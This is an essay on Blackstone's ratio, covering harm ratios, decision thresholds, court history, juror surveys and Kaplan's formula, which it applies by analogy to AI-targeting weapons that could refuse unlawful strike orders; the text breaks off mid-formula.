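# Blackstone's ratio and the weighing of wrongful action against wrongful inaction, from criminal trials to machines that can refuse lethal orders

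## Two kinds of error and three meanings of a ratio

Blackstone's ratio is a maxim of English criminal law. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries*, which set out the law of England in the 1760s, that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". Lawyers have repeated the line ever since, mostly when discussing how strong the evidence must be before a court may punish someone. Outside criminal law too, anyone who must decide under uncertainty whether to act can be wrong either way, and the two mistakes are seldom equally bad. A doctor deciding whom to call back after a scan faces this problem, as does a soldier who receives an order that looks illegal.

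The question now extends to weapons that use AI to pick targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, cites a Ukrainian drone maker's account that ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers, with AI picking the targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, as reported by The New York Times and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states meeting in Geneva had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules for such weapons.

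A weapon that picks its own target does part of a soldier's work, and soldiers have a duty to refuse some orders. If engineers build a machine that can also refuse, could they give it a ratio like Blackstone's, setting how many lawful strikes it should forgo rather than carry out one unlawful strike? And if they borrow the ratio from the criminal courts, where does the comparison between a court and a weapon fail?

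### Four outcomes

A criminal court gives a yes-or-no answer to a question whose true answer perhaps only the defendant knows. *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification* (Cullerne Bown, 2018) compares the court to a home pregnancy test, which also gives a yes-or-no answer. Each can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Defendant is guilty | Defendant is innocent |
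|---|---|---|
| **Court convicts** | Rightful conviction | Wrongful conviction |
| **Court acquits** | Wrongful acquittal | Rightful acquittal |

Convicting an innocent person is *wrongful action*, doing serious harm to someone who should have been left alone. Acquitting a guilty person is *wrongful inaction*, failing to act when the facts called for action.

A machine that can carry out or refuse orders to strike is in a position like the court's. It must correctly judge whether each order is lawful under the law of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict.

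| | Order is lawful | Order is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine carries out the order** | Rightful compliance | Wrongful compliance |
| **Machine refuses the order** | Wrongful refusal | Rightful refusal |

*Wrongful compliance* means that the machine carries out an order it should have refused. It corresponds to the wrongful conviction, because in both cases someone suffers who should not have. *Wrongful refusal* means that the machine refuses a lawful order it should have carried out, and it corresponds to the wrongful acquittal.

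The table's boxes leave out some outcomes. Cullerne Bown concedes that some prosecutions end without a verdict, and a machine might wait or ask a human to confirm instead of striking or refusing. Lawfulness is a narrower test than rightness, since a person might think a legal strike is wrong. The table uses lawfulness because military courts apply that test to soldiers.

### The trouble with "false positive"

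A wrongful conviction is the kind of error usually called a *false positive*, at least in medicine. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, notes that it is also called a false alarm in signal detection theory, which studies how people and instruments tell signals from noise, and a Type I error in statistics. "False positive" suits trials well enough, since the positive finding is "guilty" and punishment follows from it.

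A machine that screens its orders for illegality works the other way round. A positive finding means that the order is unlawful, and it leads the machine to do nothing. A false positive is then a wrongful refusal, and a false negative is a strike that should not have happened. The same machine may well also check whether the object in its camera is a military target. In that check a positive finding leads to a strike, so a false positive can kill a bystander. An engineer who promises to cut false positives could therefore be promising fewer wrongful deaths or more, depending on which check the engineer means.

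Specialists also mislabel these outcomes. A table in Jellema's *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2025) labels an innocent defendant who goes free a "false positive" instead of a "true negative", though the next table, on preventive sanctions, is correct. The terms "wrongful compliance" and "wrongful refusal" avoid this problem because they name what the machine did with the order.

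### Measuring how good a decision-maker is

Cullerne Bown asks the reader to imagine knowing, with "god-like insight", how two trial policies would turn out over the same set of cases. The numbers have to be invented, because no court knows how many of its verdicts are wrong.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, convicted | 560 | 288 |
| Guilty, acquitted | 1,300 | 1,572 |
| Innocent, acquitted | 7,913 | 8,197 |
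| Innocent, convicted | 385 | 101 |

Of the 10,158 defendants, 1,860 (about 18 per cent) are guilty. That share is the *base rate*, the proportion of all cases that have the feature one is looking for. For a machine that screens its orders, the base rate is the proportion of orders that are unlawful.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a procedure catches. Policy X convicts 560 of the 1,860 guilty defendants, a sensitivity of 30 per cent, while policy Y has a sensitivity of 15 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of the other cases that the procedure correctly rules out. In a trial, this is the share of innocent defendants who go free, which is 95 per cent under X and 99 per cent under Y. Policy Y protects the innocent better but lets more of the guilty go, and most choices about trial rules involve the same kind of trade-off.

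Someone looking at a conviction from outside usually wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The *predictive value* is the share of alarms (here, convictions) that are right, which is 59 per cent under X and 74 per cent under Y. People easily forget that it depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the procedure. *A Bayesian Model of the Litigation Game* (2015) gives the example of a court that errs one time in ten, with guilty and innocent defendants alike. If nine defendants in ten did wrong, then out of a hundred the court rightly holds 81 liable and wrongly holds one liable, so nearly every finding of liability is correct. If only one in ten did wrong, the same court rightly holds nine liable and wrongly holds nine others liable. Half its findings of liability are then mistaken, although its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

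### Ten to one, read three ways

Which of Cullerne Bown's two policies is better depends on what Blackstone's ten means, and people use it in at least three ways. It can mean how bad the errors are, how many of them occur, or how sure a decision-maker must be before acting. Jellema illustrates this kind of decision with an umbrella, and the example works for all three meanings.

Suppose a woman thinks getting soaked is nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day for nothing. Her *harm ratio*, or how many times worse she considers one kind of error than the other, is nine to one. It is a value judgement that she can make without knowing anything about the weather.

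Each morning she checks the forecast and takes the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. That figure is her *decision threshold*, the probability above which a decision-maker acts, and it follows from her harm ratio. Over ten days that each have a 10 per cent chance of rain, she would expect to carry the umbrella needlessly on nine days if she always took it, or to get soaked on one if she always left it at home. She considers these equally bad, so above 10 per cent she does better to take the umbrella.

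At the end of the year she counts the days she carried the umbrella needlessly and the days she got wet. The proportion between them is her *error count ratio*, the number of errors of one kind for each error of the other. It need not be anywhere near nine to one. If she lives in a town where the forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, she always takes the umbrella, and in a hundred days she can expect to carry it needlessly on seventy and never get soaked. If she moves to a drier town where the forecast is always 5 per cent, she never takes it and gets soaked on about five days in a hundred. Her values and her rule are the same in both towns, but her errors run seventy to none in the first and none to five in the second.

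DeKay makes the same point about juries. With a harm ratio of ten, jurors should convict only when they are at least 91 per cent sure. DeKay shows that this threshold can lead to any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, including one with more innocent people convicted than guilty people freed. The ratio depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on what share of defendants are guilty. Many writers have mistakenly supposed that the threshold would produce about ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction.

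Scholars still disagree about how to read Blackstone's ratio. Cullerne Bown defines it as a proportion between false acquittals and false convictions, which is an error count, and Jellema reports that various authors want courts to produce roughly ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. This would be a strange target, because a legal system that convicted one innocent person and let no guilty person go would have to release ten criminals to meet it. The legal scholar Daniel Epps, whom Cullerne Bown quotes, thinks no one seriously wants exactly ten to one. He treats the ratio as shorthand for a looser duty to reduce the risk of convicting the innocent, even if that means more errors overall.

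The harm reading fits Blackstone's words better. He says one state of affairs is better than another, which implies that a wrongful conviction is at least ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but implies nothing about how many of each a court will produce. Ross reads him this way in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*. So, in effect, does Günther (2026) in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, who lets the number grow with the punishment, so that wrongly convicting someone of murder weighs more than wrongly convicting someone of shoplifting. The harm reading also answers Cullerne Bown's puzzle, provided that only the errors count. If a wrongful acquittal does one unit of harm and a wrongful conviction ten, policy X does 5,150 units and policy Y 2,582, so Y is much better. Neither policy's error count ratio is ten to one (X's is about three to one and Y's nearly sixteen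 to one), but that does not matter for this purpose.

The three readings also differ for a machine that can refuse orders. "Ten to one" might mean that one wrongful compliance is as bad as ten wrongful refusals. It might be a prediction, or a demand, that the machine will wrongly refuse ten orders for each one it wrongly carries out. Or it might be a loose way of saying how sure the machine must be that an order is lawful before it strikes. An engineer can directly set only the last of these. The error count depends on the machine's accuracy and on the orders people send it.

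An engineer who sets a decision threshold also sets a harm ratio, even without thinking about it. Software that forecasts defendants' behavior, such as whether they will appear in court, is a familiar example. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) explains that programmers commonly sort people into "will" and "will not" at a probability of 0.50, which implicitly assumes that both errors are equally bad. If missing a true case is twice as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold should drop to 0.33. If the false alarm is three times as bad, the threshold should rise to 0.75. A machine that can refuse lethal orders would have a harm ratio in the same sense if its code contained a threshold.

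### Standard of proof and burden of proof

Courts rarely put a number on their threshold. Instead they use a *standard of proof*, which sets how convincing the evidence must be for the court to find a fact proved. Ross describes the two main standards in English-speaking countries. Criminal trials require proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most civil cases, such as disputes over contracts or an employer's negligence, require a party to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, usually understood as "more likely than not". Ross gives the example of a sometimes unreliable friend who promises to come for a beer at seven. The friend is more likely than not to turn up, which meets the civil standard, but a reasonable person could doubt it.

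The *burden of proof* is the duty of one side to prove its case, so that it loses if doubt remains. In a criminal trial the prosecution has this burden. To convict someone of theft, Ross explains, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused took the property and meant to; the accused need not prove anything. The standard of proof sets how much doubt is too much, while the burden determines which side loses when there is that much. A court needs both because, as Ross puts it, it cannot end its work with a "maybe". A machine ordered to strike a target that is about to move out of range must also either fire or hold back, so whoever builds it has to decide how sure it must be and which of the two it does when it is not sure enough either way.

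## Criminal trials: better that ten guilty persons escape

Blackstone's famous line comes from his rules for trials of felony, the most serious class of crime. One rule was that "all presumptive evidence of felony should be admitted cautiously", because the law would rather let ten guilty persons escape than make one innocent suffer. Presumptive evidence is roughly what lawyers now call circumstantial evidence. For example, a jury hears that the accused had the stolen horse and infers that he stole it. Blackstone then passed on two rules from Matthew Hale, a judge of the previous century. A court should not convict a man of theft just because he cannot account for goods he has, unless there is proof that someone stole them. Nor should it convict anyone of murder until someone has found the body, because Hale knew of two cases in which courts had executed people for killing someone who was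 still alive.

The maxim was therefore advice about weak evidence, for courts that could not undo a wrongful execution. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, notes that in Blackstone's day and earlier, death was the only penalty for many crimes. He thinks this explains how the maxim became famous but gives no compelling reason to keep it now.

### Other numbers

People had been making the same comparison for centuries with other numbers. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a half-joking law review article, collects dozens of examples and cites a source for nearly everything.

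| Who | Guilty people who should escape | What the one innocent person would otherwise face |
|---|---|---|
| Moses Maimonides, Jewish jurist, 12th century | 1,000 | Execution |
| John Fortescue, English chief justice, 1471 | 20 | Execution |
| Matthew Hale, 17th century | 5 | Execution |
| William Blackstone, 1760s | 10 | "Suffering" |
| Benjamin Franklin, 1785 | 100 | "Suffering" |

None of these figures seems to come from a calculation. Maimonides used his thousand to support the rule that a court may never execute anyone on presumptive evidence. He feared that once judges accepted less than certainty, they would accept a little less each time, until they convicted "according to the judge's caprice". Thomas Starkie, who published a book on evidence in 1824, put the figure at ninety-nine but explained that he meant an indefinite number. Hale, whose five is the lowest figure in the table,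 conceded that good direct evidence of witchcraft is hard to get, so many undoubtedly guilty people would escape. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted five for executions and reportedly favoured ten for imprisonment, which is backwards if a worse punishment should call for a higher number.

John Adams, later president of the United States, made early use of the maxim in December 1770, when he defended eight British soldiers on trial for shooting and killing people in Boston that March. He told the jury that it would be better to acquit all eight, even if they were guilty, than to convict any one who was innocent. Adams spoke of "many" guilty persons escaping and did not give the number ten.

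### Courts quote the maxim but enforce no number

The US Supreme Court first used the comparison in *Coffin v. United States* (1895), to show the age of the presumption of innocence, the rule that a court treats the accused as innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. The majority cited Athenian law, the Roman emperor Trajan, Fortescue, Hale and Blackstone. These authorities disagree about the ratio, and Volokh notes that the Court did not commit itself to one.

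In *In re Winship* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. It reversed the decision of a New York judge who had found a twelve-year-old boy responsible for stealing $112 on the balance of probabilities. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in a separate concurring opinion that the standard rests on a value judgement of American society that convicting an innocent man is "far worse" than letting a guilty one go free. Lawyers have cited his opinion more widely than the majority's, but Harlan did not say how much worse. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Court said that the risk society bears to protect the innocent has limits, and that Harlan's aphorism gives little guidance about where they lie. Two years later the Court declined to apply the preference to the commitment of mentally ill people to hospitals.

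The Court came closer to using the maxim in a calculation in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), a case about whether a state could use juries of five. Two researchers had calculated that juries of six to eight do the least total harm if a wrongful conviction counts ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal. Justice Harry Blackmun called the weighting "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption", and the Court rejected Georgia's five-person juries. The ten-to-one ratio was used only to weigh harms in one step of an argument about jury size, and nobody proposed it as a test for verdicts.

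State courts have been more willing to give a number. By Volokh's count, as of 1997, twenty-one of the fifty states had no ruling on the ratio. Nine had settled on one guilty person freed for each innocent person convicted, and four (Georgia, Michigan, North Carolina and Utah) on ten. New Mexico's courts said ninety-nine and Oklahoma's a hundred. Others said "many" or "some". Ohio's courts mostly said ninety-nine from 1848 until 1963, when one of them said "a few" for capital cases, although one would expect a higher number there. US military courts said five in 1951 but had used one since 1957.

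In this tally, Volokh enters a "one" whenever judges say that it is better for a guilty person to go free than for an innocent one to go to prison, so Harlan's "far worse" counts as a one too. A one therefore means that the court puts the harm ratio somewhere above one, not that it thinks the two errors equally bad.

The number a state's courts quote does not change how much evidence is needed to convict. Oklahoma's courts quote a higher number than Missouri's, which say one, but both states require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some courts do not want jurors to hear the maxim. Alabama's supreme court often upheld trial judges who refused to read it to the jury, reasoning that the law "recognizes no such comparison of numbers". The supreme courts of California and Illinois also considered it merely argumentative. An engineer looking for a ratio to copy would find that courts quote many but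 use none of them to decide cases.

### Why a court should lean towards acquittal

The most common defence of the maxim is that a wrongful conviction does more harm than a wrongful acquittal. But someone might also hold that the state must be especially careful before punishing, regardless of how those harms compare. Findley (2018) relies on this second idea in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*. He reads "beyond reasonable doubt" as expressing the value that people need to be very sure of guilt before they permit the state to take someone's life, liberty or property as punishment. A burglar also does harm, but a court that jails an innocent woman does so deliberately, in the name of every citizen, and with force that she may not lawfully resist.

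Findley also treats the jury as a check on government. Jurors sometimes acquit a defendant they believe is guilty because they think the law is unjust or want to rebuke the prosecutor. He does not count this as an error, since the American constitution gives juries that kind of control. The majority in *Winship* worried, more practically, that the criminal law loses its moral force if people doubt whether those it condemns are guilty.

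Several twentieth-century regimes that wanted unchecked power reversed the maxim, which gives the argument from power some support. The Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* quotes Communists in the Chinese region of Jiangxi in the 1930s, who said it was better to kill a hundred innocent people than to let one guilty person go, and a similar Khmer Rouge slogan about arrests. Volokh attributes another version to Feliks Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police. These examples show why a state's power to punish needs a limit, but not that the limit should be as strict as Blackstone's, since a country could weigh the two errors equally and still be far from Dzerzhinsky's position.

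### Bentham's auction and Stephen's bad guns

Jeremy Bentham founded utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare. He distrusted the way writers kept raising the ratio. "Public applause has been, so to speak, set up to auction," he wrote. One writer would save several guilty men rather than condemn an innocent one, the next ten, then a hundred, then a thousand, until someone demanded absolute certainty before any conviction. Under that rule, a court could punish nobody. Bentham's complaint applies to any harm ratio that can rise without limit, because if a wrongful conviction counts as bad enough, the best policy is to close the courts. He also thought courts did not have to choose between protecting the innocent and punishing the guilty, because a good procedure could protect the innocent completely without letting criminals off.

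James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, objected that letting guilty people escape harms others. He wrote that Blackstone's maxim is like a proposal to give soldiers bad guns because missing ten enemies is better than hitting one friend.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a bad gun makes the soldier less accurate all round, whereas a high standard of proof is more like an order to hold fire until he is sure whom he is aiming at. That order spares friends but lets some enemies get away. An enemy who gets away can still shoot back, though, so this part of Stephen's objection holds. "Everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing," he went on, and something also depends on how the innocent man came under suspicion. On this view there is no single harm ratio, even for criminal trials, since ten pickpockets at large do less damage than ten bombers. A British writer made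 the same point during the Irish Republican Army's bombing campaign, asking what use ten to one was if the ten went on to kill a hundred schoolchildren.

### Counting the victims of freed offenders

Volokh ends with a story about a Chinese law professor who heard a British lawyer explain that his countrymen thought it better for ninety-nine guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be executed. The professor asked, "Better for whom?"

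The philosopher Larry Laudan tried for years to answer that question with data. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (Laudan, 2008) argued that Blackstone's ratio is the wrong thing to look at when setting a standard of proof. An innocent person risks being falsely convicted of a serious crime, and also risks being attacked by someone who was falsely acquitted. Laudan thought that a fair judgement of the system must compare these two risks. He and the legal scholar Ronald Allen pursued the same theme in "Deadly Dilemmas" (2008).

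The comparison needs a count of wrongful acquittals, and hardly anyone had tried to make one. Laudan's *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent* attempts one for violent crime in the United States in 2008. Of about 595,000 people arrested, some 232,000 were not convicted. Only 15,000 of these went free after a trial, while prosecutors or judges dropped the charges against the other 217,000.

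To estimate how many defendants acquitted at trial were guilty, Laudan drew partly on Scotland, where juries could choose between "not guilty" and "not proven". In homicide cases in the mid-2000s, 71 per cent of acquittals were "not proven" verdicts, which he took to mean that the jurors thought the defendants probably guilty. He also used an older American study in which judges gave their own view of cases that juries had decided. He settled on 75 per cent of acquitted defendants, or somewhat more than 11,000 people.

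For the dropped charges, Laudan used surveys of prosecutors' reasons. In about 56 per cent of cases the reason had nothing to do with innocence, such as a shortage of staff or the defendant's agreement to testify against an accomplice. Laudan assumed that two-thirds of these defendants were guilty, because juries convict about two-thirds of those who go to trial. This gave him another 81,000 guilty defendants.

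Laudan's total came to about 93,000 wrongful acquittals and about 11,000 wrongful convictions, a ratio of between eight and nine to one. He gave a false negative rate of about 40 per cent, but this is the share of freed defendants who were guilty. The term normally means the share of guilty defendants who went free, which on his figures would be about 21 per cent.

Laudan's estimate of the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions is not far from ten to one, which he considered too high given the crimes that freed offenders go on to commit. In Findley's account of Laudan's later work, a violent offender whom the system wrongly lets go commits another 1.2 violent crimes on average, so a wrongful acquittal causes 1.2 harms. A wrongful conviction causes 2.2 harms, one to the innocent prisoner and 1.2 through the real criminal, who is still at large, so it is a little under twice as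 harmful. Laudan proposed that courts try repeat violent offenders under the lower standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, which lies between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and keep the higher standard for people with no record.

Findley's main reply is that nobody can know these numbers. Measuring how often verdicts are wrong requires an independent way of finding out who committed the crime, and in most criminal cases there is none. Findley therefore considers Laudan's error rates little more than guesses. The harm figures are no firmer, because they count years of wrongful imprisonment as a single harm, equal to one violent crime of any kind. They also treat everything the real criminal does later as a result of the wrongful conviction, although acquitting the innocent defendant would not by itself have caught the real criminal.

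Another problem is that Laudan's 81,000 counts only people whose charges fell away for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Lowering the standard of proof would not fix a shortage of prosecutors' staff. It could affect the 11,000 or so defendants whom juries acquitted, and perhaps some guilty defendants whose cases prosecutors dropped as too weak, a group Laudan did not count. Findley similarly objects that Laudan offers no evidence for blaming most wrongful acquittals on the standard of proof.

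Findley also reports that Laudan wanted to bring the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions closer to two to one, because that is the ratio of the harms. This treats a ratio of harms as a target for the ratio of errors, the mistake DeKay found in many readings of Blackstone.

Some of Findley's criticism would also apply to Blackstone's admirers. He denies that "beyond reasonable doubt" stands for a probability, whether the 90 per cent or more that Laudan assumed or the 91 per cent that follows from a harm ratio of ten. He says that jurors do not work with known probabilities, and that the phrase makes even a juror who believes the defendant is guilty think twice. The evidence that police and lawyers bring to court probably affects the verdict more than the wording of the standard does. He would therefore rather improve the evidence, which can reduce both wrongful convictions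 and wrongful acquittals, than reduce one by increasing the other. He expects that Laudan's proposal would fall hardest on poor people and minorities and put more innocent people in prison.

It isn't clear how far American courts favour defendants in practice. In *Criminal Law 2.0*, Kozinski (2015), then a federal appeals judge, noted that lawyers like to boast of a system tilted towards the accused, but that very few defendants go free after trial. He left open whether this is because prosecutors, knowing how much they must prove, decline to charge many guilty people.

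### Could the principle hurt the innocent?

Laudan worried about the victims of crime, while Epps argued that leaning towards acquittal might harm innocent defendants themselves. People usually defend the Blackstone principle, Epps's name for the looser duty he reads into the ratio, by imagining themselves on a jury, where they would much rather free a guilty man than jail an innocent one. Epps accepted that a juror may well feel this way, but denied that anyone can work out from this feeling how to design a system, because criminals, police, legislators and voters all respond to the rules. So he imagined one system that follows the principle and one that does not, and asked how life in them would differ.

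When courts follow the principle, convictions are harder to get. Fewer people fear punishment, fewer people who would reoffend are in prison, and crime rises. More crime leads to more arrests and more trials of innocent people, so the number of wrongful convictions could rise even if the rate falls. As an invented example, suppose a strict rule cuts the share of innocent defendants who are convicted from 4 per cent to 3 per cent, but the number of innocent people on trial grows from 10,000 to 14,000. Wrongful convictions then rise from 400 to 420.

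Voters also want something done about the crime, and legislators respond with longer sentences, broader criminal laws and cuts to other protections for defendants. Longer sentences are the natural response, because a state that convicts fewer offenders can maintain deterrence by punishing each of them more. An innocent person who is convicted will then serve the longer sentence too. Employers and neighbours will also treat him worse after his release, because people who think their courts almost never convict the innocent will take his conviction as proof of guilt.

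Epps's last step is political. Most voters do not expect to face a criminal charge and have little sympathy for people who are charged. If they also believe that the courts punish only the guilty, they can ignore how the system treats defendants. If they recognized the risk of wrongful conviction, they might care more, out of sympathy or because it could happen to them. Epps was unsure how large all these effects were, but thought that together they could outweigh what the innocent gain.

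Bronsteen and Masur (2015), in *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle*, accepted that one should look at the whole system but found that Epps had counted only one side of it. If legislators respond with broader laws and longer sentences, those measures reduce crime, making it "utterly uncertain" which system has more crime. Some innocent people also benefit without going to trial, because prosecutors who expect to lose do not charge them.

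Bronsteen and Masur's most concrete evidence comes from research on how prison affects well-being. Prisoners adapt, so the tenth year is much less bad than the first. The damage that lasts after release, to family ties, work and health, is almost as great after one year inside as after ten. Going to prison at all therefore does severe harm, while a sentence of twenty years is worse than one of ten by much less than people assume. They conclude that if the principle cuts an innocent defendant's chance of prison by a quarter and lengthens the sentence in proportion, he is far better off with it. They concede that this would not settle the matter if Epps were right that the principle raises the total number of wrongful convictions.

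Laura Appleman, a law professor, rejected the whole exercise in a 2015 reply. A criminal case sets the state against an individual, she argued, and only a criminal conviction can take away someone's liberty, privacy and sometimes life. She thought that giving up the principle would put an extra burden on people already at the margins of society. Epps (2016), in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, answered that severe punishment does not by itself favour the principle, because a state can choose between punishing a few people harshly and more people mildly. He also cited the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's point that severity raises the stakes of wrongful acquittals by the same factor, and so leaves the balance unchanged. This is a good answer to the point about severity, but a weaker one to the idea that the state has a special duty not to punish the innocent. Epps says he dealt with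 that idea at length in 2015, and he allows that it may yet prove sound.

In *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, Johnson doubted that the harms Epps described would occur, and thought many of the forces behind them would be at work under any rule. He also argued that making convictions easier would hurt people at the margins most. Prosecutors would bring more borderline cases. Public defenders, whom the state pays to represent the poor, are already overworked and would do each case worse, while a rich defendant's lawyer would do as well as before. Epps replied that prosecutors today may well avoid winnable cases against people with excellent lawyers, so a lower standard of proof might also catch some wealthy offenders who now escape. He did not know which effect would be larger, and said Johnson had persuaded him that the question needs more work.

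Epps eventually conceded that his analysis was incomplete and one-sided and had not shown that the principle hurts the innocent on balance, and he thought it premature to change any rules. He still held that a judgement about one case does not settle how to design a system. None of his critics really answers this claim, and Bronsteen and Masur accept it. It applies fairly strongly to writing the same ratio into thousands of machines, because the people giving the orders would soon learn what the machines refuse and adjust their orders.

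### Whether jurors share the preference

When Christopher Michael Sanchez went on trial for assaulting a public servant, his lawyer wanted to ask potential jurors how far they agreed, on a scale of one to five, that it is better for ten people to go free than for one to be convicted. The judge refused the scale but allowed a yes-or-no question. In *Error Aversions and Due Process*, Garrett and Mitchell (2023) think the lawyer had good reason to ask. American law relies on jurors to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, but they found that most Americans do not share the underlying preference for acquitting the guilty over convicting the innocent.

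Earlier surveys had suggested the opposite. Bastian, in *Aversion to Error*, describes how the form of the question affects the answers. The General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults, has asked since 1985 which mistake is worse, and about 75 per cent have said convicting an innocent person. An international survey in 2016 put the figure at 61 per cent. Both surveys made people choose one error or the other. When Garrett and Mitchell let about 9,000 respondents say that the errors are equally bad, 57 per cent did. After further samples brought the total above 12,000, the share was 63 per cent, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*.

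The result held among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and across offences. At least half of respondents rated the errors equal whether the question was about rape, vehicular manslaughter or drunk driving. Of the rest, a sizeable minority thought wrongful acquittals worse, and some of them would accept several wrongful convictions to avoid one wrongful acquittal. People who rated the errors equal tended to be more afraid both of becoming victims of crime and of being falsely accused. Before the big surveys, the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) had already carried the abstract of a study by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, according to which college undergraduates seemed largely indifferent between the two errors.

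Respondents who answer "equally bad" may mean only that both outcomes are terrible, not that they have weighed the harms and settled on a ratio of one to one. Survey respondents like a middle option, as the researchers acknowledge. When the survey removes that option, most people still lean towards Blackstone's view.

The answers do predict how people vote in a case, though, which makes them harder to dismiss. In a study by Garrett and Mitchell, participants acting as jurors all saw the same evidence. Of those who cared most about avoiding wrongful acquittals, 58 per cent voted to convict, against 25 per cent of those who cared most about avoiding wrongful convictions. Most participants fell between these two groups, but those who rated the two errors equally bad were also readier to convict than those who agreed with Blackstone. The instruction about reasonable doubt evidently does not remove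 the difference. Garrett and Mitchell suggest that jurors may understand the instruction and try to follow it, while their feelings about the two errors affect both how strong the evidence seems and how much of it seems enough to convict.

With Jesse Lopez and Jessica Gettleman, they have since tested whether a lawyer can do anything about this. The Wilson Center, where Garrett is faculty director, describes a study in which a nationally representative sample read about a burglary trial. In one version the defence lawyer made an ordinary argument, and in the other the lawyer reminded the jurors that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. The reminder did not sway participants who were inclined to convict. The study used one written scenario, and another wording might work better, but the result suggests that quoting the maxim changes few minds.

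The team also looked at decisions people make before a trial. Attitudes to the two errors affected whether a witness would pick someone out of a line-up, but had little to do with whether someone would call the police about a stranger fiddling with a doorknob at night. That choice seemed instinctive. Garrett and Mitchell would therefore rely less on the standard of proof as the main protection for the innocent. They want courts to screen out weak cases before trial and to limit more carefully what evidence a jury hears.

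## Turning ten to one into a probability of guilt

Judges who quote Blackstone's ratio hardly ever calculate with it, but the calculation takes only a few lines. John Kaplan, an American legal scholar, published it in 1968, and Alan Cullison independently published much the same idea a year later. Both treated convicting an innocent person as ten times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one, and asked how sure a juror must be of guilt before convicting does less harm, on average, than acquitting.

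### Kaplan's formula

Call the probability of guilt *p*, the harm of a wrongful conviction *C* and the harm of a wrongful acquittal *A*. A conviction does harm only if the defendant is innocent, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. An acquittal does harm only if the defendant is guilty. Multiplying each harm by its probability gives the expected harm of each verdict:

- convicting: (1 − *p*) × *C*
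- acquitting: *p* × *A*

The juror should convict when acquitting has the larger expected harm, that is, when *p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *C*. Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*A* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*A* + *C*), which is the same as *p* > 1 / (1 + *A*/*C*).

If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A juror who is 90 per cent sure of guilt should acquit, because the expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1 if she convicts and 0.9 if she acquits. At 92 per cent, the figures are 0.8 and 0.92, so she should convict.

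A court that follows this rule knowingly accepts that it will convict some innocent people. Imagine eleven defendants, each with a 10/11 probability of guilt. If the court convicts them all, it should expect one to be innocent. If it acquits them all, it should expect ten guilty people to go free. This is the choice in Blackstone's maxim, and at a harm ratio of ten the two outcomes are equally bad. One in eleven is the largest risk of convicting an innocent person that the rule allows for any single defendant. The evidence against many defendants will be stronger than the rule requires, so fewer than one in eleven convicted people should be innocent.

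The same formula converts the other historical numbers.

| Harm ratio | Threshold | Innocent people among those convicted exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 5 (Hale) | 83% | 1 in 6 |
| 10 (Blackstone) | 91% | 1 in 11 |
| 20 (Fortescue) | 95% | 1 in 21 |
| 100 (Franklin) | 99% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 (Maimonides) | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 |

Blackstone's and Franklin's ratios differ by a factor of ten, but their thresholds are only eight percentage points apart. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, quote the federal judge Jack Weinstein, who made the conversion in *United States v. Fatico* (1978). He matched a standard of 95 per cent with twenty guilty people going free, and 99 per cent with a hundred. He thought Blackstone would have chosen somewhat more than 90 per cent.

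Kaplan's formula is meant for jurors who want the truth but are still unsure of it when they have to vote. That is a reply to an objection mentioned in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on his article, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, that jurors should look for the truth instead of the least harmful verdict.

### What a correct verdict is worth

Kaplan's formula counts only the harm of mistakes. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), included all four outcomes of a trial, since convicting a guilty person or acquitting an innocent one may also be worth something. Jellema gives a simplified version of Tribe's formula, which comes from Laudan and his co-author Saunders:

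threshold = (rightful acquittal − wrongful conviction) / [(rightful conviction − wrongful acquittal) + (rightful acquittal − wrongful conviction)]

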